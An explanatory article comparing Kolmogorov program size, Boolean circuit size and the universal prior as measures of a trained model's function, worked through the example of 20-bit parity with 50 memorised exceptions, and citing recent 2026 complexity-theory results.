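# Program size, circuit size and the universal prior as measures of what a learned algorithm costs to describe

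## What it means to count the cost of a learned algorithm

Machine learning produces a model by adjusting a large set of numbers until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. The finished model computes a function, which assigns an output to every input. Researchers were studying how much information it takes to specify a function before modern neural networks existed, and most of the tools for this come from two branches of theoretical computer science. Algorithmic information theory measures an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Circuit complexity measures a function by the number of logic gates in the smallest circuit that computes it. A third measure, the universal prior, assigns an output the total probability of all programs that produce it when each program's bits are chosen by coin flips.

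Interest in applying these measures to trained models comes from the old idea that a learner can describe its data in fewer bits than a plain list would take if it has found a regularity in the data rather than only stored it. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) builds a theory of statistical inference on this link between learning and compression. A trained model may well combine rules with stored data, following a rule on most inputs and memorising a few answers that break it, and the measures need not agree on how large a description that mixture requires.

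### Data, weights, algorithm and function

Parity on strings of 20 bits is a small artificial example. The rule outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even, and there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible inputs. Let f be the function that matches parity except on 50 randomly chosen inputs, where the answer is flipped. A network that computes f has learned parity and memorised 50 exceptions, about one input in 21,000. A network that had learned only parity would agree with f on 99.995% of inputs.

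The "complexity" of such a network can refer to its training data, its weights, the algorithm it learned or the function it computes. The training data are pairs of inputs and labels, perhaps 100,000 of the million possible, including the 50 wrong labels. The weights are the numbers that training produces. The learned algorithm is the procedure that the network carries out with those weights, and the function is just the mapping from inputs to outputs.

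Different weights can carry out the same algorithm. For example, swapping two of a network's internal units together with their connections changes the weights but not the algorithm. Different algorithms can also compute the same function. A program can find the parity of a string of bits by counting the 1s, by keeping a single bit and flipping it at each 1, or by looking up the answer in a table with a million entries.

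The training data do not determine the learned function either. Pearlmutter and Rosenfeld (1990), in *Chaitin-Kolmogorov Complexity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, contrast a network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which answers each query from the most similar stored examples. Anyone with the classifier's program and the training data can rebuild the classifier exactly. A network also starts from random weights, and some of that randomness ends up in the function, as if the training set had included random information. They argue that this makes the function more complex and its generalisation worse.

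Program size, circuit size and the universal prior all measure the function. Program size and circuit size are minimums over all the programs or circuits that give the right outputs, so two networks that compute f by different routes get the same figure, even if one route is clumsy. To measure an algorithm, one counts the bits of a particular program or the gates of a particular circuit, and that count is an upper bound on the function's program size or circuit size. Weight norms, such as the sum of the squared weights, and the size of a compressed weight file measure the weights. The compressed file, together with the code that unpacks and runs it, is a program for the function, so their combined size is also an upper bound on program size. A weight norm gives no such bound without a further theorem. Minimum description length (MDL) is the principle of choosing the hypothesis that gives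 the shortest total description of the data, and its codes measure the training labels.

### Codes and bits

A code assigns a string of bits, called a codeword, to each object in some set. In a prefix-free code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends without a separator. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) gives the example of four symbols with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. The message 0111100 splits in only one way, into 0, 111, 10 and 0.

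A prefix-free code can have only a few short codewords, because no codeword can begin with another. Half of all long bit strings begin with 0, so the codeword 0 uses up half of them. A two-bit codeword uses up a quarter, and a codeword of l bits uses up a fraction 2⁻ˡ. These fractions cannot add up to more than one, which is the Kraft inequality, Σ 2⁻ˡ ≤ 1. Conversely, any list of codeword lengths that satisfies the inequality belongs to some prefix-free code. In the four-symbol example, the fractions are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to exactly one.

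Shares that add up to one form a probability distribution, so a codeword of length l corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ˡ, and an outcome of probability p gets a codeword of −log₂ p bits, rounded up to a whole number. Each extra bit halves the probability, and ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a thousand. The correspondence holds even when the probabilities implied by a code are nothing like the real frequencies, though messages are then longer on average. We can therefore read any description length as a prior probability, and any prior as a set of description lengths.

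Marking where a description ends takes relatively few extra bits. A whole number x, for example, takes about log₂ x bits in binary, and the standard prefix-free code adds roughly 2 log₂ log₂ x more to mark where the number ends.

### Program size

A universal machine can imitate every other computing machine when given a suitable program. For a fixed universal machine, the program size K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine print x and halt. The programs must form a prefix-free set so that the Kraft inequality applies. A "plain" version of the measure without this requirement gives slightly smaller values. The results below hold for both versions.

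Grünwald compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line loop can print. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and with very high probability no program for it is much shorter than one that contains the whole sequence and prints it. The third is irregular but has about four times as many zeros as ones, so it can be compressed to about 7,200 bits. Most coin-toss sequences can't be compressed much because there are far fewer short programs than sequences. At most one string in 1,024 has a program ten or more bits shorter than itself.

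For a function f, K(f) is the length of the shortest program that returns f(x) when given x. When the inputs have a fixed length, this is almost the same as the program size of a string. The outputs of f, listed in order, form a string of 1,048,576 bits. Adding a short loop turns a program for the function into a program for the string, and adding a short lookup does the reverse. Grünwald and Vitányi note that the two measures differ when input length is unlimited, because no finite check can establish that a program agrees with a function on every input.

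Three people arrived at program size independently. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, used the lengths of inputs to a universal machine to set prior probabilities. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English reprint of a 1965 paper, wanted to measure the information in a single object, such as a novel, without inventing a probability distribution over possible novels. In 1966, Chaitin asked for the length of the shortest program that produces a given binary sequence.

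The definition refers to one particular machine, and the invariance theorem limits how much that choice matters. Let U and V be universal machines, and let v be a program for U that interprets programs written for V. If y is the shortest V-program for x, then v followed by y makes U print x. Hence

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |v|,

where |v| is the length of the interpreter. An interpreter in the other direction gives the reverse inequality. The two program sizes therefore differ by at most a fixed number of bits, the invariance constant, which is the same for every x. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, likens the trick to a self-extracting archive, a compressed file with its own decompressor attached at the front.

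The proof needs a machine that accepts v followed by y without modification. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) describes a universal machine that runs only programs written out twice. This doubles the size of every program, and no constant bounds the increase, so the theory excludes such machines.

The constant matters more for small objects than for large ones. Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices of machine to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which is negligible for the text of *War and Peace*. Grünwald warns that the theorem gives little help with small data samples. Parity takes one line of code, quite possibly fewer bits than the interpreter, and almost no bits in a language with a built-in parity instruction, so a bit count for the rule alone reflects the language at least as much as the rule.

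### Why program size has only upper bounds in practice

No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one did, and that together with a short search loop it took 10,000 bits. The loop goes through all strings in order until it finds the first x with K(x) above one million, and prints it. Such an x exists because there are only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer. Specifying the number one million takes 20 bits, plus a few to mark its end. So a program of barely more than 10,000 bits prints a string whose shortest program supposedly exceeds a million bits, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out longer programs for computing K, since we can always raise the number in the loop.

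We can still compute upper bounds on K(x). One method runs every program up to a little longer than x for t steps and keeps the length of the shortest one that has printed x so far. As t grows, this length falls and eventually reaches K(x), but Vitányi shows that no procedure can decide whether it has done so. An ordinary file compressor gives an upper bound with less computation, which is the combined length of the compressed file and the decompressor. Vitányi's work with compressors assumes that natural data contain mainly the kinds of regularity that a good compressor finds. The digits of π are the standard example of data without this property, since they come from a short program that no such compressor would discover.

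Lower bounds for individual objects are much harder to prove. Shen proves Chaitin's theorem that a formal theory whose theorems are all true can prove "K(x) > n" only for n below some constant, which Shen puts at no more than roughly 100,000 for most natural choices. The result of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a program size far above that, but formal set theory cannot prove it. Likewise, a researcher can show that a trained model's function is simple by exhibiting a short program for it, but has no comparable way to show that the function is very complex. Counting arguments avoid this limit only for typical members of a large set, which is why the 50 exceptions in the parity example are drawn at random.

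Program size also ignores running time. Kolmogorov called this an important disadvantage, since a short program may need computations "of a thoroughly unreal duration". One valid description of a model's function is a program that contains a training set and a training script and repeats the entire training run before answering its first query. Time-bounded complexity, which limits running time or penalizes it, removes such cases, though Grünwald and Vitányi remark that it lacks some of the original's elegant properties.

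### Circuits and truth tables

A circuit has no loops, so it cannot economise in that way. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Complexity Theory*, describe a Boolean circuit as a diagram that shows how to derive an output from an input using AND, OR and NOT. Formally, it is a directed graph without cycles. The input nodes have no incoming edges, every other node is a gate that combines the values reaching it, and some nodes serve as outputs. The circuit size of a function is the number of gates in its smallest circuit. Conventions vary slightly, and *Boolean Circuit Complexity of Regular Languages* (2014) adds the number of outputs to the number of gates. In *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949), Claude Shannon studied how to find the best circuit with a given behaviour, and judged this harder, and more important in practice, than analysing an existing circuit.

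Parity shows how the count works. A circuit can test whether exactly one of two bits a and b is 1 by computing (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), which takes four gates. It combines the first two input bits in this way, then combines the result with the third bit, and so on. Twenty bits need 19 such steps, or 76 gates. A program would state the step once and loop over it, but the circuit contains a separate copy for each repetition, so its size measures the amount of computation as well as the length of the description. The circuit also works only for 20-bit inputs, while the same program handles any length.

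Gates and bits are different units. Describing a gate means specifying its type and the sources of its two inputs, which takes about 15 bits in a circuit with 20 inputs and 76 gates.

The truth table of a function lists its output for every possible input, so a function on n bits has a table of 2ⁿ rows. University of Waterloo's *Boolean Circuits & Formulas* uses this table to prove that every function on n bits has a circuit with at most n(2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1) gates. For 20 bits, this crude upper bound is about 42 million gates, while parity can be computed with 76.

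### The rule and its exceptions

A two-part code states a model and then the data given that model. In Grünwald's example, the data are a scatter of points, and the code gives the coefficients of a polynomial and then each point's distance from the curve, so the second part covers only the model's errors. If L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D once the receiver has H, the total is L(H) + L(D|H). A high-degree polynomial makes the first term large and the second small, while a straight line usually does the reverse. The minimum description length (MDL) principle selects the hypothesis with the smallest total. But the same hypothesis can have a large L(H) in one code and a small L(H) in another, which Grünwald considers a real defect of the simple version of the principle.

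The shortest program for an object has this form as well. *Meaningful Information* splits it into a description of a machine and a program for that machine. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) treats the first part as the regularities in the object and the second as whatever is irregular relative to them. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to trained networks. They encode each training label in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gives that label, and then add the size of the compressed weights and of the code for the architecture and the decompressor. The sum is an upper bound on the program size of the labels given the inputs.

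For f, the natural first part is parity and the second is a list of the 50 exceptional inputs. The list can omit the outputs, since each is the opposite of what parity gives. Where the list belongs depends on what the network has learned. If the network computes plain parity and gets the 50 wrong, they are errors, and their description length counts toward L(D|H). If it has memorised them, they are part of the function, and their description length counts toward L(H). The random draw also matters, because if the exceptions had been the first 50 inputs in numerical order, one more line of code would cover them all and they would amount to a second rule.

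Writing out the truth table of f takes 1,048,576 bits, while parity alone takes a line of code or at most 76 gates. The question is how many bits and gates the parity rule and the 50 exceptions each require, how much each lowers the prior probability, and whether the three measures lead to the same conclusions about a model that has learned both.

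## Program size against circuit size: what the theorems prove

The 76-gate circuit for parity on 20 bits unrolls a loop, writing out in full every repetition of steps that a program states once. Nikolai Red'kin proved in the early 1970s that the smallest circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates for parity on n bits has 4(n − 1) gates, so 76 is the minimum for 20 bits. For 1,000 bits the circuit needs 3,996 gates, while the program stays the same.

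Each circuit handles only one input length, so computing parity at every length takes an infinite family of circuits. The circuits in a family need not follow a common pattern. For example, the nth circuit could always output 1 if the nth program halts and always output 0 otherwise. Each circuit needs only two gates, but no program computes the function at every length, because no program can decide which programs halt. At any single length the function is constant and has a very short program, so the comparisons below fix the input length n.

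### Translating between circuits and programs

Any circuit can be turned into a program by listing its gates after a fixed routine that evaluates them in order. In a circuit with S gates and n inputs, naming the source of a gate's input takes about log₂(S + n) bits, so the list takes O(S log S) bits. The routine has a fixed length, so K(f) exceeds the length of the list by at most a constant. A function with a small circuit therefore always has a fairly short program, but the encoding can be wasteful. Parity's 76 gates take roughly 1,140 bits in this form, although the rule can be stated in fewer. Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2022), in *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks*, use this encoding to compare programs and circuits as languages for a learner's hypotheses.

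When a program is translated into a circuit, the circuit's size depends on the program's running time. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules and reads and writes one tape cell per step. A run of t steps can be drawn as a grid with a row for each step and a column for each cell the machine could reach. The content of each square depends only on the three nearest squares in the row above, so a fixed number of gates can compute it. The grid has on the order of t² squares, so the circuit has on the order of t² gates.

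Most of those gates do nothing useful, because a cell can change only while the machine's head is on it. The circuit still needs them, since the head's path may depend on the input. In the 1970s, Nicholas Pippenger and Michael Fischer rearranged the machine so that its head takes the same path on every input of a given length, which lengthens the run by a factor of about log t. The circuit then needs gates only where the head is known to be, so its size drops to the order of t log t. Claus-Peter Schnorr's version also accounts for the size of the machine. As Pinon and colleagues quote it, a machine with R rules that takes t steps becomes a circuit of at most αRt log t gates, where α depends only on the number of tapes and the size of the alphabet.

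So a short program that runs quickly has a fairly small circuit. If the program finishes within about nᶜ steps, the description of the circuit is at most about nᶜ log² n times as long as the program.

The simulation gives only an upper limit on circuit size, however, and a circuit can often skip much of the program's work. The program from the previous section, for example, repeats an entire training run before it answers its first query. Simulating it literally would take gates for every operation of that run. But the run doesn't depend on the query, so a circuit can have the trained weights built in as constants and use gates only for the computation that uses them. The circuit's description then has to include the weights, whereas the program's has to include the training data and the script. Either description could be smaller, depending on how the size of the data compares with the size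 of the network.

### What a typical function costs

Program size and circuit size nearly agree for functions with no structure. This follows from a counting argument that Claude Shannon first made for networks of relay switches and that also works for gates.

There are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ functions on 20 bits, one for each way of filling in the truth table. In a circuit of 30,000 gates, two bits are enough to specify a gate's type and 15 to specify each of its two sources, which makes 32 bits per gate and 960,000 bits in all. So there are at most 2⁹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ such circuits, and they compute fewer than one in 2⁸⁸⁰⁰⁰ of the functions. This overcounts the circuits, because renumbering the gates changes the description but not the circuit. Correcting for the repetition removes almost half the bits per gate and raises the lower bound on the number of gates most functions need to about 2ⁿ/n for n input bits,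 or about 52,000 for 20 bits.

Allowing a circuit to make some errors doesn't shorten its description much. A counting step in Pinon and colleagues' proofs implies that at least half of all functions on n bits need a circuit description of about 2ⁿ(1 − H(ε)) bits, even if the circuit may be wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs. Here H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the binary entropy, the average number of bits per answer needed to record whether it is an error. For 20-bit inputs and a 10% error rate, the description still needs about 557,000 bits.

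Every function of 20 bits has a circuit not much larger than the lower bound. The previous section's crude estimate was 42 million gates, but about 394,000 are enough if the circuit reuses its parts. The circuit is built from selectors, which are small circuits that pass on one of two values according to an input bit. Each selector takes three gates if all selectors for the same bit share a NOT gate. A tree of 131,071 selectors uses the first 17 bits to pick one of 131,072 functions of the last three. Only 256 different functions of three bits exist, so the circuit can compute each of them once and send the result to every place in the tree where it is used.

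In 1958 Oleg Lupanov found a construction whose gate count has the same leading term as the lower bound. It arranges the truth table as a grid with 2ᵏ rows, one for each setting of the first k input bits, and 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ columns, one for each setting of the rest. It cuts the rows into strips of height s, so each column within a strip is a pattern of s bits, and columns with the same pattern can share gates. Sorting the columns by pattern takes about 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ gates per strip, or about 2ⁿ/s gates across all 2ᵏ/s strips. Lupanov chose k and s so that s is close to n and the rest of the circuit needs comparatively few gates, which gives a total of about 2ⁿ/n. The match holds only for large n. With 20 input bits, the value of s used in the proof isn't positive.

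A circuit of 2ⁿ/n gates takes about 2ⁿ bits to describe, because each gate takes about n bits after correcting for renumbering. A typical function's program size is also about 2ⁿ bits, since most truth tables can't be compressed. Measured in bits, program size and circuit size therefore differ only on functions with some regularity, which are the only functions a learner has any hope of learning from examples.

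### How far apart the measures can be

The most extreme examples come from programs that run for a very long time. The Busy Beaver number BB(9) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with nine states and two symbols can take on a blank tape before it halts. The function that adds BB(9) to its input has a short program. The rule table of the record-holding machine fits in about 108 bits, and the rest of the program only has to run that machine, count its steps and do the addition. This program exists even though nobody knows which machine holds the record. A circuit for the same function, however, would need more output wires than there are atoms in the observable universe, because even BB(6) exceeds a tower of fifteen tens, each the exponent of the one below.

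Here the circuit is large because the answer is long. A slow program with a one-bit answer may still have a tiny circuit. For example, whether x + BB(9) is odd depends only on the last bit of x and on whether BB(9) is odd, so the smallest circuit is either a wire or a single NOT gate. We don't know which is correct, but circuit size is the number of gates in the smallest correct circuit, whether or not anyone could find it.

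For functions with one output bit, Lupanov's bound limits how much larger the smallest circuit can be than the shortest program, and some short programs come close to that limit. One such program goes through all functions on n bits in a fixed order, stops at the first one that needs more than 2ⁿ/n gates, and computes that function. Its length is constant apart from the value of n, and Shannon's counting argument guarantees that the search succeeds at 20 bits. Pinon and colleagues use a variant in which even an approximate circuit has to be large, and show that a learner that prefers small circuits can need on the order of 2ⁿ/n times as many examples as one that prefers short programs. A circuit for such a function would fit on a chip at 20 bits, if someone could carry out the search, but would need more than 10⁸⁷ gates at 300 bits.

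These programs are useless in practice, and the gap is very different for programs that run fast. Parity has a program of constant length but needs 4(n − 1) gates, a gap of order n. For programs that take nᶜ steps, the simulation theorem limits the gap to roughly nᶜ log² n. Pinon and colleagues ask whether the gap for fast programs can grow clearly faster than n, and find that proving either answer would be a major theorem. If their length-based guarantee could establish an advantage for fast programs that grows like n¹⁺ᵞ for some positive γ, then some function with a fast program would need more than a constant multiple of n¹⁺ᵗ gates, for some positive t. If the advantage never grows faster than n in this sense, then P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. The reason is that if P equalled NP, a fast program could search for functions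 that need large circuits, and the advantage would grow that fast.

As of 2022, the best lower bounds for any function in NP were linear, such as 5n minus a term that grows more slowly than n. For 20-bit inputs, that is around 100 gates, while nearly every function needs 52,000. Researchers could not prove that any particular natural function was one of these hard ones.

In November 2026 an OpenAI model produced the first lower bound above linear for such a function, in a paper about multiplying matrices. The function is element distinctness, which tests whether all the words in a list are different. A short, fast program can compute it by sorting the list and comparing neighbours. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the paper assumes a faster multiplication method and uses it to compress networks that test distinctness, repeatedly,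 until they are smaller than a separate lower bound permits for networks in which every node handles at most three bits. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that OpenAI did not point out what the result meant for ordinary circuits, and that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed this after publication.

The missing link is a short translation, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) supplies it in the proof checker Lean. A circuit with n inputs and s gates becomes a network of at most n + 3s + 2 nodes. For a long enough list of 2ʷ words with 2w bits each, n bits in total, it follows that a circuit needs more than

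(n·w^η − 3n)/4

gates, for some positive constant η. Since w is close to log₂ n, this is of order n(log n)^η. The proof shows that η exists without giving its value, so it yields no gate count for a list of any given length. The proven gap between a constant-size, fast program and its circuit is now a little more than linear. It still falls short of n¹⁺ᵗ, because a power of log n eventually drops below every positive power of n.

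Other results from the same weeks have less bearing on circuit size as defined here. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits whose gates add and multiply. Such a circuit has to produce a polynomial as a formal expression. The theorem doesn't carry over to Boolean circuits, because they only have to output the right bits and might do so by a method with no algebraic counterpart.

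### Measures that charge for running time

Program size charges nothing for time, and a circuit has separate gates for every step that depends on the input. Several measures lie between the two. Leonid Levin's Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t : program p prints x within t steps }.

The logarithm in Kt comes from a search over programs. In phase i, the search runs every program p of length at most i for 2^(i − |p|) steps. A program that needs t steps first finishes in phase |p| + log₂ t, rounded up, and the search finds x after about 2^Kt(x) steps in total. Adding one bit to the program or doubling its running time delays the discovery by one phase. Unlike K, Kt is computable, because a program that runs for too long can no longer achieve the minimum.

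The time term greatly increases Kt for the program that looks for a function with no small circuit. For 20-bit inputs, going through all the circuits of up to 52,000 gates takes more than 2⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps, which adds over 900,000 bits. Kt is hardly higher for a program that prints the million-bit truth table. The time term also rules out a short description of "plus BB(9)", since even the logarithm of BB(9) is astronomically large. But it adds little for a program that repeats its own training run, since 10²⁵ operations add only 83 bits. Excluding such descriptions requires a measure that gives more weight to running time.

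KT, which Eric Allender introduced, charges for time in full but asks for less output. The program receives a position i and has to return only the ith bit of x:

KT(x) = min { |p| + t : for every i, program p returns bit i of x within t steps }.

The machine can look up any bit of p directly, so it needn't read the whole program. If x is the truth table of a function, the position i is an input to the function, and t is the time needed to answer one query. For parity on 20 bits, both the program and the time are small, even though the table has over a million entries. For the program that retrains before it answers, t is at least 10²⁵, and a description that stores the weights has a far smaller total of program size and time.

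For functions that depend on all their inputs, KT and circuit size are polynomially related, meaning each is at most a fixed power of the other, up to constants. This follows from the translations above. A circuit of S gates gives a program of O(S log S) bits that answers a query in a number of steps polynomial in S, and a program of length |p| that answers in t steps gives a circuit of size polynomial in |p| + t. The two values can still be far apart. For example, a quadratic relation allows a function with a circuit size of 1,000 gates to have a KT of a million. The same families of functions can have low complexity by both measures, even if the measures rank two particular functions differently.

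Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior turns a charge for time into a probability. It uses the same phases as Levin's search and gives x the weight

S(x) = Σᵢ 2⁻ⁱ Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the inner sum runs over the programs that produce x in phase i. (Schmidhuber also counts programs whose output merely begins with x.) A program that needs t steps contributes from phase |p| + log₂ t onward, and adding up those phases gives it a weight proportional to 2^(−2|p|)/t. Doubling the running time halves the weight, and an extra bit of program divides it by four. Schmidhuber's premise was that an outcome becomes less likely in proportion to the time needed to compute it. The universal prior, by contrast, gives a slow program the same weight as a fast one of equal length.

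### Finding the smallest circuit

Circuit size is computable, unlike program size. Given a truth table, one can try every circuit with one gate, then every circuit with two, and so on until one matches. But there are usually too many candidates for this to be practical. Showing by brute force that 75 gates are too few for parity on 20 bits would mean checking on the order of 2¹¹⁰⁰ descriptions. Red'kin avoided this search by using specific properties of parity, but a trained network's function rarely has known properties that allow a similar proof.

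Complexity theorists call the general task the Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP). Given the full truth table of a function and a number s, the problem is to decide whether some circuit of size at most s computes the function (Jackman, 2026, *XOR-SE in PTIME*). Jackman counts only two-input gates, which would lower the count for parity on 20 bits to 57. The input is the table, which has 2ⁿ rows, so an algorithm is considered fast if it runs in time polynomial in 2ⁿ. The problem is in NP because one can check a proposed small circuit against every row in that time.

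Nobody has a fast method for measuring circuit size, and Kabanets and Cai (2000) argue in *Circuit minimization problem* that there probably isn't one, since it would have several surprising consequences. One is that it would break much of cryptography, which relies on functions that have small circuits but that no fast test is supposed to distinguish from random functions. Random functions nearly always need enormous circuits, by Shannon's count, so measuring circuit size would distinguish them. The same obstacle makes it hard to judge from a model's outputs whether a simple mechanism produces them, because the outputs can look patternless even when a small circuit produces them all.

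Proving that MCSP has no fast algorithm would also prove that P ≠ NP, because MCSP is in NP. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) lists that question as open on 3 December 2026. Theorists therefore ask whether MCSP is NP-complete, meaning at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Jackman described this as unknown in March 2026. Part of the difficulty, Kabanets and Cai explain, is that a proof of NP-completeness would probably also give strong lower bounds on circuits for functions computable in exponential time, which the methods available to them could not prove. Ilango (2023), in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle*, gives evidence that MCSP is NP-complete. He proves that a standard NP-complete problem reduces to finding the smallest circuit when circuits may also consult a shared random function.

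In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that 3-SAT, the best-known NP-complete problem, takes time exponential in its number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the new 3-SAT algorithm does not speed up NP problems in general, because rewriting them as 3-SAT can add too many variables. The standard rewriting of circuit search adds too many because it uses a variable for the value of every gate on every row of the table, or about 80 million variables for 76 gates and 20 inputs. The circuit itself takes only about 1,140 bits to describe, so trying every circuit would still be quicker than running the new algorithm on that formula.

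A training set gives a learner only a partial table, with outputs for some of the inputs. Hardness is better established for partial tables than for full ones. Finding the smallest circuit that agrees with a partial table is NP-hard under randomised reductions, so a fast method for it would give fast randomised methods for every problem in NP. Unless such methods exist, no efficient training procedure can find the smallest fitting circuit for every set of examples.

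## The universal prior: adding up all the programs

Program size depends only on the shortest program for an output, and circuit size only on the smallest circuit. The universal prior counts every program. Imagine a universal machine that reads its program one bit at a time, with a fair coin supplying each bit as the machine asks for it. The discrete universal prior m(x) is the probability that the machine prints x and halts:

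m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p that print x and halt.

If a string had only three programs, one of 100 bits and two of 103, its prior probability would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰ + 2 × 2⁻¹⁰³, or 1.25 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Real strings have infinitely many programs, but the sum stays finite because the programs form a prefix-free set and obey the Kraft inequality. Vitányi (2012) points out in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* that the same sum would diverge on a plain machine. The probabilities of all outputs add up to less than one because some programs generated by coin tosses never halt.

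### Why many long programs imply a short one

In principle, a string could have a high prior probability without having any short program, if enough long programs printed it. The coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s, rules this out. It states that

−log₂ m(x) = K(x) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for an error that never exceeds a fixed number of bits, whatever x is.

The shortest program for x is one term of the sum, so m(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)). To show that K(x) is at most a constant more than −log₂ m(x), Shen treats codewords as blocks of memory. The procedure runs all programs in parallel, and whenever one halts, it adds that program's weight to a running tally for its output. Each time the tally for x passes a power of one half, such as 1/1,024 or 1/512, the procedure reserves a new block for x of half that size. Each new block for x is at least twice the size of the last,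 so together they take up no more than m(x), and the blocks for all strings fit into a total of one. The largest block for x corresponds to a codeword at most about two bits longer than −log₂ m(x). A decoder of fixed length can repeat the process to find which string a given block was reserved for, so the codeword and the decoder together form a program for x.

So if 2⁵⁰ programs of 150 bits each print x, they contribute 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to the prior, and x must also have a program of about 100 bits plus a constant. As a further consequence, Gács (2021) shows in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* that the number of programs tied for shortest is below a constant that is the same for every object.

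For a function given by its truth table, the discrete prior and program size are therefore nearly the same measure on different scales, while circuit size differs from both. But agreement "up to a constant" is weaker for probabilities than for lengths. A 10-bit discrepancy is trivial in a description of a million bits, yet it changes the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of about 1,000.

A learner usually has to describe labels when the inputs are already known, and whether the coding theorem holds in this case depends on how conditional probability is defined. Vitányi proves the theorem for a machine that has the inputs on a separate tape while coin flips supply the program. If conditional probability is instead defined by the usual formula, as the joint probability of labels and inputs divided by the probability of the inputs, its negative logarithm can differ from program size by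 an amount that can grow with the logarithm of the inputs' length.

### Predicting the next bit

Solomonoff wanted to predict how a sequence continues, and the discrete prior is awkward for that because its programs have to halt. The sequence prior M uses a machine that writes its output one bit at a time, never erases, and may run forever. Hutter's *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines M(x) as the probability that the output starts with x when coin flips supply the program. After x, the next bit is 1 with predicted probability M(x1)/M(x).

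A run of zeros shows how the two priors differ. Under the discrete prior, a program for a string of n zeros has to specify where to stop. About half a million whole numbers n have exactly 20 binary digits, and each gives a different string, so the discrete probabilities of these strings average less than one in 500,000. Under M, a single program that prints zeros forever contributes to every run of zeros, so M gives every run at least that program's weight.

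The coding theorem doesn't quite carry over to M(x). Levin conjectured that −log₂ M(x) would match, up to a constant, the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, by Schmidhuber, recounts that Gács refuted this, so for sequences the long programs sometimes add more than a constant factor to the shortest program's contribution. The shortest program's length exceeds −log₂ M(x) by at most about the number of bits needed to write down −log₂ M(x) itself, which is some 20 bits when −log₂ M(x) is a million. Program size K(x) exceeds −log₂ M(x) by at most about the number of bits needed to specify the length of x, which is small for a truth table with 2²⁰ rows.

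### Short programs and unused bits

The factor 2^(−|p|), which gives short programs more weight, can be derived by treating all long programs alike. *From SLT to AIT*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire AI, gives every string of a fixed length T the same prior probability. If a program needs only the first l bits, the remaining T − l can take any values without affecting the output. That program therefore accounts for 2^(T − l) of the 2ᵀ strings, a share of 2⁻ˡ.

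With T = 1,000, a 100-bit program for parity accounts for 2⁹⁰⁰ strings, while a 600-bit program accounts for 2⁴⁰⁰. A learner that picks a string at random is therefore 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely to get the 100-bit program as the 600-bit one, even though it doesn't select for length. The coin-flip definition of m works the same way, because the machine stops reading bits once it has a complete program.

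Gács gives an exact version of this count. Among all strings of n bits, the fraction that are programs for x is 2^(−K(x, n)) up to a constant factor, where K(x, n) is the size of the shortest program that prints both x and the number n. The argument requires that the unused bits can take any value without changing the output. In a neural network, changing an apparently unused weight can still alter the output, so separate theorems and experiments on networks are needed to determine whether random weights favour simple functions.

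### The regret bound

Suppose several predictors, called experts, each assign a probability to each possible next label. When a label occurs, an expert's log loss is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to that label. If ν(x) is the product of these probabilities over a sequence x, the expert's total loss is L(ν, x) = −log₂ ν(x), which is also the number of bits needed to encode x using the expert's probabilities.

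A mixture gives each expert νᵢ a positive weight wᵢ in advance, with the weights adding up to at most one, and assigns x the probability ξ(x) = Σ wᵢνᵢ(x). No term of the sum is negative, so ξ(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x) for every expert. This property is called dominance. Taking logarithms gives

L(ξ, x) − L(νᵢ, x) = log₂ (νᵢ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂ (1/wᵢ).

The left side is the mixture's regret, its extra loss compared with an expert. The right side depends only on that expert's initial weight.

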